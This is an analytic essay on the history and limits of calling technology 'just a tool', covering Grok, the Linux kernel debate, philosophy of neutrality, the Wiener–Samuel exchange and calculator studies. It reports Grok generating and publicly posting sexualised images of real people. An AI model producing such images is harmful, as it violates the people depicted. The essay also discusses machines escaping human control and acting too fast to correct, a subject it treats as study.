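# "It's Just a Tool": The History of a Claim about Calculators, Software and AI, and Where It Fails

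## What does it mean to say that a technology is just a tool?

"It's just a tool" is a common reply to worries about a new technology. The reply rests on the mere-tool claim that a technology only carries out its user's purposes, so its effects are the user's doing. The American gun lobby uses a well-known version, "Guns don't kill people, people kill people", and people now say much the same about artificial intelligence (AI).

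In early January 2026, users of the social network X were using its chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of real people into sexual images. One defender of Grok wrote, "A pen doesn't decide what gets written. The person holding it does" (Roboin, *Misuse of Grok image editing on X is surging*, 2026). That same week Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, was arguing with other developers over guidelines for machine-written code in the kernel, the core of the operating system. He wrote on their mailing list that he wanted the guidelines to be a "just a tool" statement (Torvalds, 2026). In July he told programmers who dislike AI that it "is a tool, just like other tools we use" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

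The phrase serves three different purposes in these examples, though its wording hardly changes. In July, Torvalds used it to reassure, if rather brusquely. He was answering a comment that a position under discussion looked broadly hostile to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, according to Virtualization Review's *Linus Torvalds Says Linux Kernel Is Not an Anti-AI Project* (2026). He was not requiring anyone to use AI. He argued that programmers have always used tools and that AI is another one. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* begins in the same way, noting that contributors have long generated code with tools. However, it adds that such tools can increase the volume of contributions while reviewers' time stays scarce, so it helps to know which parts of a contribution came from a person.

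The comparison with a pen places blame on users. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports separate estimates by The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate that Grok created and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. X's safety account announced that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, said that it generates images "only according to user requests" (Deccan Herald, *Musk says unaware of Grok generating explicit images of minors*, 2026). xAI later sued a user over child sexual abuse material that it says he made with Grok (The A.V. Club, *Elon Musk's xAI sues users for creating deepfake CSAM*). But Musk also said that xAI had programmed Grok to refuse illegal requests,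 which weakens the comparison, because pen manufacturers don't decide what their customers may write. If a company decides which requests succeed, its decisions partly explain the output, even where the user is plainly guilty.

Third, people use the phrase to deflate hype. In January Torvalds complained that enough people already think "sky is falling" or expect AI to revolutionise software engineering, and he wanted the kernel's documents to side with neither group. *It's just a tool* (2026), in the risk newsletter Complex Machinery, went further and predicted that generative AI would prove to be a humble tool and a fad. But calling something a tool does not imply that it is humble or a fad. An excavator is a tool, and in July Torvalds called AI a tool and insisted in the next sentence that it is clearly a useful one.

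So each use of the phrase needs different facts to support it. Reassurance depends on whether the safeguards that worked for older tools still suffice. Putting all the blame on users requires showing that their choices explain the outcome, and deflating hype requires showing that the effects are modest. A programmer who writes as Brett Codes (2026) complained in *AI is not "just a tool"* that people say the phrase either to trivialise AI or to excuse their use of it. That is a fair description of some speakers, but it doesn't settle whether what they say is true.

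### The debate over neutrality

Philosophers have mostly debated the value-neutrality thesis, which is closely related to the mere-tool claim. It holds that only the uses of artefacts are good or bad, not the artefacts themselves. Boaz Miller's *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021) illustrates it with a knife, which can be used to murder an innocent person or to peel an orange for a starving one. Sybren Heyndels's *Technology and Neutrality* (2023) collects some popular versions. Noam Chomsky reportedly compared technology to a hammer, equally good for building a house and for crushing a skull. The mathematician Hannah Fry pointed out that GPS began as a means of launching nuclear missiles and now helps to deliver pizzas. Few philosophers of technology accept the thesis, and explicit defences of it are rare. The fullest is Joseph Pitt's 2014 paper "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill".

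One of Pitt's targets was Langdon Winner, who argued in 1980 that artefacts can embody political choices. Winner's example is a set of overpasses above the parkways of Long Island. On his account, the planner Robert Moses deliberately made them too low for buses, and so kept Black New Yorkers who relied on public transport away from the beaches. Miller observes that a law with the same effect would probably have met opposition, whereas a low bridge went unnoticed. Bernward Joerges and other scholars have since disputed the history. Heyndels thinks the argument holds even if they are right, because he reads the neutrality thesis as the claim that artefacts *cannot* embody values, which one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute.

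Pitt argues that if an artefact contained values in any interesting sense, we could identify them there by observation, and that we cannot. He says that the plans for an overpass show a number for its height, next to many other numbers, and that in the overpass itself we find bricks and pavement. He asks where the values are: "do they have colors? How much do they weigh?" He adds that one object can mean different things to different people. The football stadium at Virginia Tech may mean prestige to the university's president and a step towards a professional career to a player, so it is unclear whose values it would contain. Pitt accepts that engineers weigh values when they decide what to build, but people do this in all their decisions, so he considers it trivial to call technology value-laden in this sense.

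Part of the trouble is that Pitt defines a value as an endorsement of some state of affairs that moves people to act. Concrete does not endorse anything, so this definition comes close to ruling out values in things from the start. Miller prefers to define a value as any basis for ranking some states of affairs above others. He then offers a test for finding values in things. If an artefact's function is value-laden, the artefact needs certain physical features to perform it well, and those features have no other reasonable justification, then the artefact embodies the value. His examples include city benches with high bars between the seats, which stop homeless people from lying down. The test depends heavily on whether the features have another justification (a city council could say that the bars are armrests), but evidence can help settle such disputes.

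Miller also denies that the point is trivial, because structures outlast the decisions that produced them. If Winner's history is right, the overpasses kept restricting access long after the attitudes behind them stopped being respectable. The New York subway is a less contested example. Its builders could have made it accessible to disabled people from the start, but doing so now would require enormous excavation.

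Heyndels reaches the same verdict on Pitt for different reasons, and thinks that some of Miller's objections fail. Miller argued that values can be present without being recognisable, as when a blind admirer of archery cannot recognise a good archer. Heyndels replies that she may well recognise one by the way the archer talks or holds the bow, and that a value which is hard to detect is still detectable. He thinks the real mistake is to treat an artefact as a mere physical object. A hammer has a function and can be bad or broken, which would make no sense if we described it only as a lump of matter. Historians and sociologists find out what things are for by ordinary empirical work. Once they establish that a sea dike is for protecting people from floods and mostly does so, they have identified the value of safety in it. Heyndels extends this to functions that no one intended, such as when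 a camera that tracks white faces but fails on black ones contributes to inequality.

A follower of Pitt could still reply that this moral appraisal applies to the designers, not to the dike or the camera. Heyndels partly agrees. He thinks the values in artefacts derive from what people intend or culpably overlook, and that people are the proper targets when we hold someone responsible. On either view, designers as well as users have to answer for the result, which is enough to undermine the mere-tool claim when someone uses it to put *all* the blame on users. Pitt feared that talk of values in machines would let people blame the machine. Miller answers that people can also evade blame by treating technology as neutral, as when arms makers say that they only supply neutral instruments, or when Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, presented himself at Nuremberg as a man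 concerned only with technical matters.

### Two objections that are easy to confuse

The claim that no artefact is neutral, not even a knife, is now a standard objection to calling AI just a tool. Frank Elavsky (2025), for example, grants in *Stop saying that AI is just a tool* that AI is a tool but objects to the word "just". He would also object to calling a hammer just a tool, because a hammer requires felled trees, mined iron and laws on the treatment of the workers who supply them. The effects of cars also depend on more than how people drive, since seat belts save good and bad drivers alike, and cars have reshaped American cities.

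*On Guns and other Devices*, an essay on the philosopher Andrew Feenberg's university website, supports the same view with an example from history. In feudal Japan, the upper class learned swordsmanship from childhood, and its rule depended on superior fighting skill. An untrained commoner with a gun could kill a samurai. The essay suggests this as one reason why the Tokugawa government collected the guns and took control of their makers. The design of refrigerators also reflects a way of life. American refrigerators are larger than European ones because American families shop by car, while many Europeans live alone and shop on foot. But a refrigerator is still a tool in the everyday sense, because it keeps food cold and stops when its owner unplugs it.

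Other critics accept that hammers and refrigerators are tools, but argue that some systems stop being tools. Lorenzo Stoakes, a Linux kernel developer, made this objection in a dispute about "AI slop", meaning poor machine-written contributions in bulk. He rejected what he called Torvalds's "cute interpretation" of language models as another tool, because "never before have people been able to do this" (quoted in Bottomley, 2026). Torvalds called the position silly. He said that people who send in slop will not label it, so a document about labelling cannot stop them. That is a sensible point about what documents can achieve, but it does not address whether language models differ from the tools kernel developers had before.

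Neither objection implies the other. Elavsky thinks that no tool is neutral, but that AI is still a tool. Pitt could be right that artefacts contain no values even if some artefacts do things that their users neither chose nor could prevent. The objection to neutrality applies to both hammers and chatbots, so it doesn't show whether there is an important difference between them. Whether some systems stop being tools is a question about particular systems, which the record of calculators, search engines and AI agents can help answer.

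### Four conditions for a tool

Answering this question requires a standard for what counts as a tool. This report uses the four conditions below, which are its own and not an established test from the literature. The model case is a carpenter using a hammer.

Calling a technology just a tool can mean that the user, not the device, sets the goal and chooses the steps towards it. A carpenter decides to put up a shelf, and chooses where the nails go and how hard to hit them.

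Control: the device acts only when someone uses it, and stops when the user stops it. A hammer on the bench drives no nails.

Calling a technology just a tool implies that its user can check the result in time to correct it. A carpenter, for example, can see a bent nail at once and pull it out before driving the next.

Calling a device just a tool implies that it is stable, meaning that its behaviour does not depend on the effects of its own earlier outputs. Hammers wear out, but the houses a carpenter has built do not change how the hammer strikes.

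When all four conditions hold, it is reasonable to attribute the effects to the user, who chose them, could see what was happening and could have stopped, and whose device behaved as it had before. Each condition is a matter of degree, and the degree depends on the user and the setting as well as the device. For example, an experienced carpenter can hear that a nail has missed the timber behind the plaster, while an apprentice may not find out until the shelf falls.

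In these terms, Musk's remark that Grok makes images only on request is a good point about control, but it does not settle the other conditions. Someone who types a request sets the goal but does not draw the picture. And because Grok posted its pictures publicly, the person who asked for one could not inspect it before others could see it.

Three developments weaken the conditions, and one example can illustrate them all. Suppose a manager has two hundred applications for a job. If she chooses whom to interview and a program prints the letters, the program only executes her choice. If she has the program choose, this is delegation, which means handing a judgement or a choice to a device, and not only its execution. Delegation weakens the condition of aim, because the program now takes a step that used to be hers. It also weakens the condition of checking. She delegated the choice because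 she had no time to read two hundred applications, so she will not read the ones the program rejected. If it rejected a good candidate, she will not be able to tell from the shortlist.

Now suppose that the program learns from the records of people the firm has hired. Rejected applicants leave no record of how well they would have worked, so after some years the program is learning mainly from the results of its own selections. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs change the data or the people that supply its later inputs. The loop breaks stability, because the program may select differently in its fifth year than in its first although no one decided that it should. A manager's careful tests from the first year may then no longer show how the program selects.

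The last development is scaffolding, the software around a language model that lets it take repeated steps, use other programs and keep notes. Without scaffolding, a model produces a piece of text and stops. The scaffolding treats that text as an instruction, carries it out, returns the result to the model and prompts it for the next step, until the task is finished or some limit ends it. The result is an agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. If the manager told such a system to fill the post, it might search for candidates, write to them and book the interviews. Scaffolding weakens control because many actions follow from one command. The manager may still be able to stop the system, but the letters may have gone out before she has a reason to.

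Failing one of these conditions does not make the hiring program, or any other system, conscious or morally responsible. A household thermostat switches the heating off because the room is warm, and the room is warm because the thermostat had switched the heating on. It therefore fails the condition of stability, and it also runs while its owner is asleep, yet no one thinks that it has a mind or deserves blame. When a system fails a condition, the user's choices no longer explain the whole result, so one has to look as well at whoever designed the system, supplied its data or decided to use it. Calling the system an "agent" does not excuse any of these people, though some critics fear that makers of AI will use the word that way.

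## How did computers come to be described as obedient tools?

The idea that a computer only follows orders is older than computers. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions" to originate anything, and that it could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. She wanted to keep readers from overestimating the machine, much as people now say "just a tool" to deflate hype. But she also warned that people who have overrated an invention tend to undervalue it afterwards, and her own expectations were high. She set out how the Engine could calculate Bernoulli numbers, a sequence used in many parts of mathematics, and thought it might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between notes in a suitable form.

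Later writers have often added the word "only" to Lovelace's remark. Mark Halpern did so in an essay for The American Scholar, under the heading "Only what we know how to order it to perform". He argued that the computer cannot think and that this makes it valuable, because it lets people think and preserves their thoughts in a form that a machine can execute. Lovelace did deny that the Engine could discover mathematical truths by itself, but she did not say that the people instructing it would always know what it was going to do. Many people read that claim into the version with "only".

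The British mathematician Alan Turing disputed that stronger version in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which proposed testing a machine by its typed answers to an interrogator's questions. He answered the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise by saying that machines surprised him frequently, though he admitted this was largely because he calculated in a hurry. He might assume that two voltages were equal, forget the assumption, and get a result he did not expect. This reply seems weak on its own, since a hammer can also surprise a careless carpenter. Turing thought the claim rested on a more general mistake, the assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. The rules of chess fit on a page or two, but a person can know them all without knowing White's best first move. Similarly, a programmer can write every rule in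 a program and still not know what it will do.

Turing then suggested building a machine with something like a child's mind and educating it. Its teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, though he might still predict its behaviour to some extent. Turing therefore found it strange to say that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do, and he pointed out in a footnote that Lovelace's statement does not contain the word "only". His argument concerns what the teacher knows, not whether the machine has a will of its own, so of the four conditions it bears mainly on checking. If people cannot foresee what a machine will do, they have to judge its results afterwards, and they need enough time to do so.

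### Giant brains and a machine called Emmy

Most people first learned about computers from newspapers and magazines, which often called them brains. *The Cosa Nostra of the Data Processing Industry* (Ensmenger, 2010) traces the phrase "giant brains" to the first popular book on electronic computers, a 1949 work by the computer consultant Edmund Berkeley. Time magazine asked in 1950 whether man could build a superman. Collier's asked a few years later whether a mechanical brain could replace its readers, and Fortune expected "office robots" to eliminate the human element from office work.

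In the early 1950s, IBM began reassuring the public that computers were not about to take over. Part of this effort was *Desk Set* (1957), a romantic comedy that IBM helped to sponsor. The film opens on an IBM showroom, and IBM supplied the equipment on the set, as well as operators and training. Spencer Tracy plays an efficiency expert who brings a computer called EMERAC, or "Emmy", into the reference library of a broadcasting company, where Katharine Hepburn and her fellow librarians suspect him of trying to put them out of work. When a technician asks Emmy about the island of "Curfew" instead of Corfu, it malfunctions, and someone has to fix it with a bobby pin. In Ensmenger's reading, the film was meant to show audiences that computers were useful but "dimwitted servants".

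The film answers a worry about jobs with a joke about intelligence, but a machine can replace a payroll clerk without knowing about Corfu. Ensmenger notices that the broadcasting company has installed a second EMERAC in its payroll department, and that nobody mentions what happened to the people there. He adds, however, that outside a small number of occupations, computers did not generally displace workers on a large scale in this period. IBM's reassurance about jobs was therefore mostly sound at the time, but for reasons that have little to do with whether computers are stupid.

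IBM may also have been protecting its sales. In *This Could Be Important*, a memoir of her decades among AI researchers, McCorduck (2019) recalls the usual story that Thomas J. Watson Sr., IBM's head, worried that loose talk about intelligent computers would scare away customers. She first heard it from Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer who had written a checkers program. She also remembers full-page advertisements from about 1981 in which IBM told an uneasy public that computers were big dumb machines that could never think. In 1983 a legislative assistant in Washington told her that IBM had approved of large government spending on a new generation of computers, on condition that nobody called them AI machines.

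The story about Watson is hearsay, and another anecdote about him suggests the opposite. According to the Centre for Computing History's *Arthur Lee Samuel*, Watson predicted before a demonstration of the checkers program that it would raise IBM's share price by 15 points, and it did. There is better evidence that the company lost interest in AI research for a time. IBM's Nathaniel Rochester had helped propose the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where the field took shape, and several of his colleagues attended. But the National Academies' *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* reports that IBM's interest then cooled, and that an internal report of about 1960 strongly opposed broad support for AI, although work on checkers and chess continued.

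In 1983 Ralph Gomory, IBM's senior vice-president for science and research, told McCorduck that the company had no bias against AI and had done excellent work on robotics and speech recognition. He granted that until a few years earlier it had not seen much potential in programs that reason with symbols. McCorduck eventually decided that he was right, and that IBM had taken AI very seriously "despite years of advertising to the contrary". If so, IBM's advertisements said what the company thought its customers wanted to hear about computers, which was not always what its researchers believed.

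### The exchange between Wiener and Samuel

The belief that computers are obedient also had a serious defender, Samuel, who argued for it against Norbert Wiener in 1960. Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He had lectured to American scientists in December 1959, and *Science* published a version of the lecture the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*.

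Wiener began with what he called an attitude of the man in the street, that nothing can come out of a machine which has not been put into it. People often took this to mean that a machine must always remain subject to its makers, who could step in and change its course at any time. Wiener wanted to reject the whole attitude, but he argued mostly against the inference that people can always correct a machine because its behaviour comes from what they put into it.

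Wiener's main evidence came from programs that played games. The simplest kind gives fixed numerical weights to factors such as the value of the pieces and their mobility, and chooses the move with the highest total. A learning program chooses moves the same way, but from time to time it reviews the record of past games, works out which weights would have corresponded best to winning, and plays on with those. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours, such programs were markedly better at checkers than their programmers. They were still clumsy in the endgame, because most of them used the same strategy even when the board was nearly empty. But their tactics could be quite unforeseen, and he concluded that they had escaped the "completely effective control" of their makers.

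Wiener granted that people can in principle understand any machine they build, sooner or later. But a fast machine may finish its task long before they understand it, and their criticism will then come too late to matter. Similarly, a driver who sees a wall may hit it before he can react. Wiener also thought that having a way to stop the machine was not enough, because the person in charge needs to know when to use it. He compared that person to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand up because he cannot sense the position of his body.

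Wiener's best-known example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner may go bankrupt, with an enormous stock of bottles he cannot sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A graver case is a learning machine that controls the weapons in a "push-button war". Its makers would have to train it on war games, because fighting enough real wars for it to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice national survival to win on points.

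In both cases the machine does exactly what people told it to do. Wiener had already made this point in an article he drafted for The New York Times in 1949. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes his prediction that machines would do what we ask of them and not what we ought to ask. In 1960 he illustrated the point with "The Monkey's Paw", W. W. Jacobs's story about a talisman that grants wishes. A father wishes for £200 and receives it from a factory as compensation after its machinery kills his son.

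Samuel answered in *Science* that September. In the passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine is not a genie, has no will and, apart from the occasional malfunction, puts out only what has been put in. Its apparent intentions are the programmer's, either specified in advance or "subsidiary intentions" that the machine derives from these by following the programmer's rules. He thought that anyone who believed otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. Freethink reproduces one newspaper's version of the story, headlined "IBM Experts Say Electronic Brains Offer No Threat To Taking Over Man's World".

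Samuel must have known what learning programs could do. By 1964 his own program consistently beat him, according to *Will the computer outwit man?*, an article in Fortune (Burck, 1964). He had given it one routine for storing past positions and their outcomes, and another for improving how it evaluated positions. He said it won because its memory, accuracy and speed let it carry out in a few seconds a detailed but unimaginative analysis that would take a person years, and he did not think this made the computer superior to people in general. He expected programs that would modify their own rules and machines that would design more powerful machines, but he thought a person would first have to show each of them how to proceed. He acknowledged one possible exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of people, but he put the chance of building one at about the chance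 that every American would have a heart attack on the same night.

### Where goals come from, and whether anyone can step in

Samuel and Wiener disagreed less than their tone suggests. Samuel was explaining where a machine's goals come from, which is a question of aim, while Wiener was asking about checking and control, or whether people can judge what a machine is doing and stop it in time. Both can be right about the bottle factory. Maximum output was a human goal, as Samuel would say, and the owner still discovered the problem too late. Wiener himself wrote of "the purpose put into the machine", so he was not suggesting that the factory had come to want bottles. His point that an owner might learn of his mistake after six months did not depend on believing in magic or denying free will.

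Part of the confusion comes from the words "put in", which can mean choosing something directly or, more weakly, writing the rules that produce it. Samuel put the weights into his program only in the weaker sense, since he wrote the rules but did not choose the values. Turing had drawn this distinction ten years earlier, when he denied that knowing some facts means knowing all their consequences. In the weaker sense, everything that comes out of an ordinary program was put in, but the programmer may not have expected the result or might not have approved of it.

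Samuel's reply also gives the mere-tool claim less support than it may seem to. By allowing for subsidiary intentions, he accepted that the program would work out some of the steps, which the condition of aim leaves to the user. He wanted it to win at checkers, but he didn't decide how much a mobile piece was worth. He also traced the machine's intentions to its *programmer*, who is often not its user. Someone who just played against his program chose neither its goal nor its rules. Anyone who now argues that an AI system's goals all derive from people likewise still has to say which people.

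Wiener overstated some things too. Samuel could have switched off the computer in the middle of a game, so losing to his program at checkers did not mean losing control of it. The defeats did show that a programmer could be unable to foresee or improve on his program's moves, and Samuel's own explanation supports this. If a person would need years to repeat an analysis that the machine does in seconds, no one can check it step by step during the game. This hardly matters in checkers, because the player can see who won and nothing else depends on the result. The learning program also failed the condition of stability, at least where it adjusted its weights to the record of games it had played itself.

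The bottle factory is a less convincing example of excessive speed. Its owner had six months to look into his warehouse, so he is partly to blame for his own ruin. Wiener's argument is more persuasive for actions that are, in his words, "so fast and irrevocable" that nobody has the information to intervene before they are over. David Johnson and Arthur Kobler, an academic and a psychologist from Seattle, applied it to military computers in an article that Burck discusses. They feared that these systems would react so quickly that the people nominally making the judgements would have no time to make them. They also thought that computers would tempt people to escape responsibility, because a machine gives a neat, consistent answer without hesitation. This worry about delegation applies even to a slow machine whose users could check its answers but would rather not.

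Burck agreed that only fools would ignore such warnings, but complained that they were based on supposition, not experience. He pointed out that experts were already studying the problem of speed, and that a company which left its decisions to a computer would be vulnerable to smarter competitors. Competition does give managers a strong reason to watch what their machines do, and it removes some of those who don't. But it punishes mistakes only after they happen, so it would not have saved the owner of the bottle factory. It helps even less with weapons, where a single mistake may be disastrous.

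Samuel held to his view long after he left IBM, which suggests that he was not simply repeating the company's advertising. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, commented on a paper from 1952, when Wiener was much less alarmed than he later became. Wiener wrote there that the dangers of the machine were not those of an independent will, but of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", which was close to Samuel's own position in 1960. Samuel thought that Wiener had later developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with automation, and that his fears had proved largely unjustified because computers had done so much good.

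By 1981 computers had done a great deal of good, and they had not taken over. But Samuel also observed that people had mainly used them to store and process information, and that the automatic factory Wiener had imagined was still not fully realised. Most of the experience Samuel appealed to therefore came from machines that gave their results to people, who could look at them before acting. It was much weaker evidence about machines that act on their results directly, which were the ones that worried Wiener.

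## Did the calculator turn out to be just a tool?

The mere-tool claim is most likely to be true of the pocket calculator. Samuel based his confidence on machines that give their results to people, and a calculator does only that. Its user picks the numbers and the operation, so it meets the condition of aim. It does nothing until someone presses a key, and its earlier answers don't affect its later ones. Only checking is in doubt, because it depends on whether the user knows enough arithmetic to notice a wrong answer. Schools give calculators to children who are still learning arithmetic, and American teachers argued for a quarter of a century about whether they should.

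### The dispute in American schools

At first, price kept calculators out of most classrooms. *Groping and Hoping for a Consensus on Calculator Use* (Mathematics Education Dialogues, 1999) reports that one engineering professor, who earned $15,000 a year, paid $350 for the HP-35, which Hewlett-Packard had introduced in 1972, but that by the early 1980s a solar-powered four-function calculator cost less than $10. *Agenda for Action* (1980), published by the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics in the US, recommended that mathematics programmes "take full advantage" of calculators and computers in every grade. But a significant part of teaching in the early grades was to continue without calculators, so that children acquired number concepts and skills directly. Students were to use calculators when long computations took more effort than their educational value justified.

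In April 1986 John Saxon, a textbook publisher from Oklahoma, led a small group of teachers in a demonstration outside the Washington hotel where the council was holding its annual conference. One of their signs read "The Button's Nothin' Till the Brain's Trained". Inside, the council adopted a statement calling for calculators at all levels and for teachers to spend the time gained on understanding, reasoning and problem-solving (Rothman, 1986, *Math*, Education Week).

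Saxon told a reporter in 1987 that calculators had their place in high school, and maybe in junior high, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Educators Adding Up Benefits of Calculators*. He worried that a child who got one too early would treat it as "a magic box" and resist the tedious practice that gives people a sense of number. Without that sense, he thought, nobody can use a calculator intelligently. He sold back-to-basics textbooks, so he had a commercial interest in drill, but his argument is still a serious one. It implies that people learn to judge a calculator's answers by doing the work the calculator takes away.

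The same newspaper article describes a lesson of the kind Saxon's opponents wanted. Fourth-graders in Santa Ana, California, pretended to eat at a Denny's with $25 to spend, and used calculators to add up their bills, including tax and tip. When one group reported a total of $24.78, a visiting teacher asked whether their change would be a dollar or fifty cents. The class said no to both, and one pupil suggested two dimes. Their own teacher thought that with pencil and paper they would have got stuck adding the prices and missed the point. Like Saxon, these reformers wanted children to be able to tell a sensible answer from a silly one, but they disagreed with him about whether years of drill had to come first.

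Officials tended to compromise. When the council asked the heads of the state school systems to endorse its policy in 1988, they debated it longer than anything else at their meeting, then endorsed it with an added statement that calculators "should not diminish the importance of gaining computational skills" (Mathis, 1988, *Using Calculators in Math Courses Doesn't Add Up, Some Chiefs Say*).

In 1999 the council devoted a whole issue of Mathematics Education Dialogues to the question. More than 360 readers had written in beforehand, and none of them suggested keeping calculators out of schools. Most thought that pupils should first learn to do the relevant mathematics without them. Lora Pitman, a high-school teacher in New Jersey, wanted teachers to think carefully about how to use calculators "as a tool rather than a crutch". Her phrase implies that good teaching has to make the calculator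 a tool, whereas calling it "just a tool" presents this as a fact about the device that settles the matter.

Others thought the calculator had already become a crutch. A teacher in Missouri wrote that some of her high-school students could not multiply seven by eight without one. Kim Mackey, who taught in Alaska, quoted an email from Anthony Gardiner, a mathematician at the University of Birmingham who had marked thousands of competition papers. Gardiner believed arithmetical fluency had collapsed within ten years among Britain's best students. He also thought pupils could no longer solve two-step problems, because teachers and examiners had learned to accept answers without working. At the other extreme, the computer scientist Anthony Ralston proposed that elementary schools stop trying to teach any proficiency in pencil-and-paper arithmetic and combine calculators with much more mental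 arithmetic.

Mackey borrowed a remark from another mathematician, Ralph Raimi, that explains why calling the calculator a tool did not easily settle the dispute. Raimi wrote that education is an artificial process for putting ideas into the mind, not answers on paper. An accountant needs the total, so a calculator that supplies it is enough. A nine-year-old's teacher already knows the total and sets the sum so that the child will work it out. The calculator may therefore let the child finish the homework without learning what it was meant to teach.

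### What the studies found

In the 1970s, researchers began to study whether calculators damage pupils' arithmetic. Ray Hembree (1984), in *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*, extracted 529 effects from 79 of their reports and combined them in a meta-analysis. This method converts the results of many studies to a common scale so that researchers can average them. The scale is usually the difference between two groups' average scores relative to the spread of scores. Hembree concluded that pupils of average ability who used calculators alongside traditional teaching became better at arithmetic and problem-solving with pencil and paper. They also liked mathematics more and thought better of their own ability. He and his supervisor, Donald Dessart, published the work in a leading journal in 1986, and it has dominated the discussion since.

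The one exception was Grade 4, when American pupils are nine or ten. In that grade, sustained calculator use appeared to damage basic skills. This fits Saxon's argument if calculators displaced practice that pupils needed at that age. But his argument also implies harm in the grades just before and after, where Hembree did not find it. The Grade 4 result may be a real effect of what pupils study that year, or it may be a quirk of the studies that covered them.

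Hembree separated the results of tests taken with calculators from those taken without them, as Aimee Ellington (2000) explains in *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators on Precollege Students in Mathematics Classes*. The distinction matters because a high score with a calculator might show only that calculators are good at arithmetic, while a score without one shows whether pupils who learned with calculators kept their own skills. Average pupils improved in both kinds of test. Pupils of high or low ability neither gained nor lost in the tests without calculators.

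Ellington then repeated the exercise for the years from 1984 to June 2000, with 53 studies and 307 effects. Pupils who had calculators in the test did significantly better at every level of ability. Her results for tests without calculators were more mixed:

| Pupils tested without calculators | Operational skills, such as computation | Problem-solving |
|---|---|---|
| Low ability, all grades | Improved | Improved |
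| Average ability, high school | Improved | Improved |
| Average ability, up to Grade 8 | No clear effect | Improved |
| High ability, all grades | No clear effect | Improved |

Two large reviews therefore found little sign of the damage that Saxon feared, though they are not fully independent. Dessart supervised both dissertations at the University of Tennessee, and in 1999 he and Ellington co-wrote an article titled "The Research Backs Calculators". A more important limit is that most of the studies added calculators to traditional teaching, so pupils still learned written arithmetic. The results support the council's 1980 policy, including its proviso, much better than they support Ralston's plan to abandon pencil-and-paper arithmetic.

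The studies also had the least evidence on the questions that worried people most. Few of Hembree's studies covered children below Grade 3. Ellington had too little data to say whether pupils kept their skills over time or could apply them to new kinds of problem. A large Australian project, summarised by Dessart and his colleagues in Mathematics Education Dialogues, fills part of this gap. It followed a thousand primary-school pupils and eighty teachers for three years, and introduced calculators before the children had learned the standard written methods. The children did better overall than a comparison group from the same schools, including at mental arithmetic, and the researchers saw no harm.

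Gardiner's account is harder to assess. He was reporting an impression, without a comparison group, and much else changed in British schools in those years. Ellington's able pupils did not lose their skills. But a controlled study compares classes that share the same examinations and expectations, so it cannot easily detect a change in the expectations themselves. If examiners across a country stop asking for working, pupils with and without calculators will all stop writing it down. Gardiner may have seen a real change that these studies could not measure, though he himself put part of the blame on the people who set and marked the papers.

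This already limits the mere-tool claim, even though the calculator is as much like a carpenter's hammer as any computing device is. In a classroom the user is a child, and adults decide when children may use calculators, what the lesson is for and what earns marks on the exam. If a fourth-grader gets worse at long division, it would therefore be odd to tell her that the result depended only on how she used the calculator.

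### A calculator with wrong answers

Hembree and Ellington asked whether people keep their skills. In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) tested whether people use those skills to check what a calculator shows them, by programming an on-screen calculator to give wrong answers.

Their first experiment involved 240 undergraduates in Louisiana, who believed they were trying out a tutoring program. Each student had six problems to solve with the calculator, and for half of the students it added 15% to the answers to the third and fifth problems. The third problem was to subtract 1942 from 1994. Some students saw only the subtraction, while others were asked how old a grandmother born in 1942 was in 1994. The right answer is 52, and the rigged calculator showed 60.

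An undergraduate can quickly catch this mistake without a calculator. A woman born in 1942 turns 60 in 2002, which is eight years too late. The last digits also show the error, since four minus two is two and the answer therefore cannot end in a zero. The researchers counted students as suspicious if they typed in the correct answer despite the display or entered the whole calculation again. Of the 94 students who used the calculator on this problem, 20 did so, or about 21%. The fifth problem was harder, 6,766 divided by 12, and the calculator showed 648 instead of 563.83. Twelve times 600 is already 7,200, so the answer must be below 600, but only 8 of 109 users, about 7%, showed suspicion. When the students could comment afterward, four out of 120 mentioned that something seemed wrong with the calculator.

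In a second experiment, with 120 students in Texas, the researchers made the errors enormous by adding 120%, so that the grandmother was now 114. This time 53 of 87 users (61%) showed suspicion. On the division problem, only 16 of 110 (about 15%) were suspicious. The researchers wondered whether the students did not care, so they ran a third experiment that offered a chance of a gift card for good performance. The students became more accurate in general, but no more suspicious of the calculator.

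These figures probably make people look more careless than they are. A student may have felt a doubt and ignored it because only course credit was at stake. Trusting a calculator is also sensible, since calculators almost never get a subtraction wrong. But people do press the wrong keys, and a mistyped digit also produces a wrong answer that looks normal, so someone who doesn't notice that 1994 minus 1942 cannot be 60 will not notice her own typing errors either.

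Both sides of the school dispute can find support here. Students who scored higher on numeracy tests were more likely to become suspicious, as Saxon would have expected, though they used the calculator as much as the others did. In the experiments with enormous errors, students were far more likely to object when the problem was about a grandmother than when it was a bare subtraction, which supports the case for lessons that use restaurant menus.

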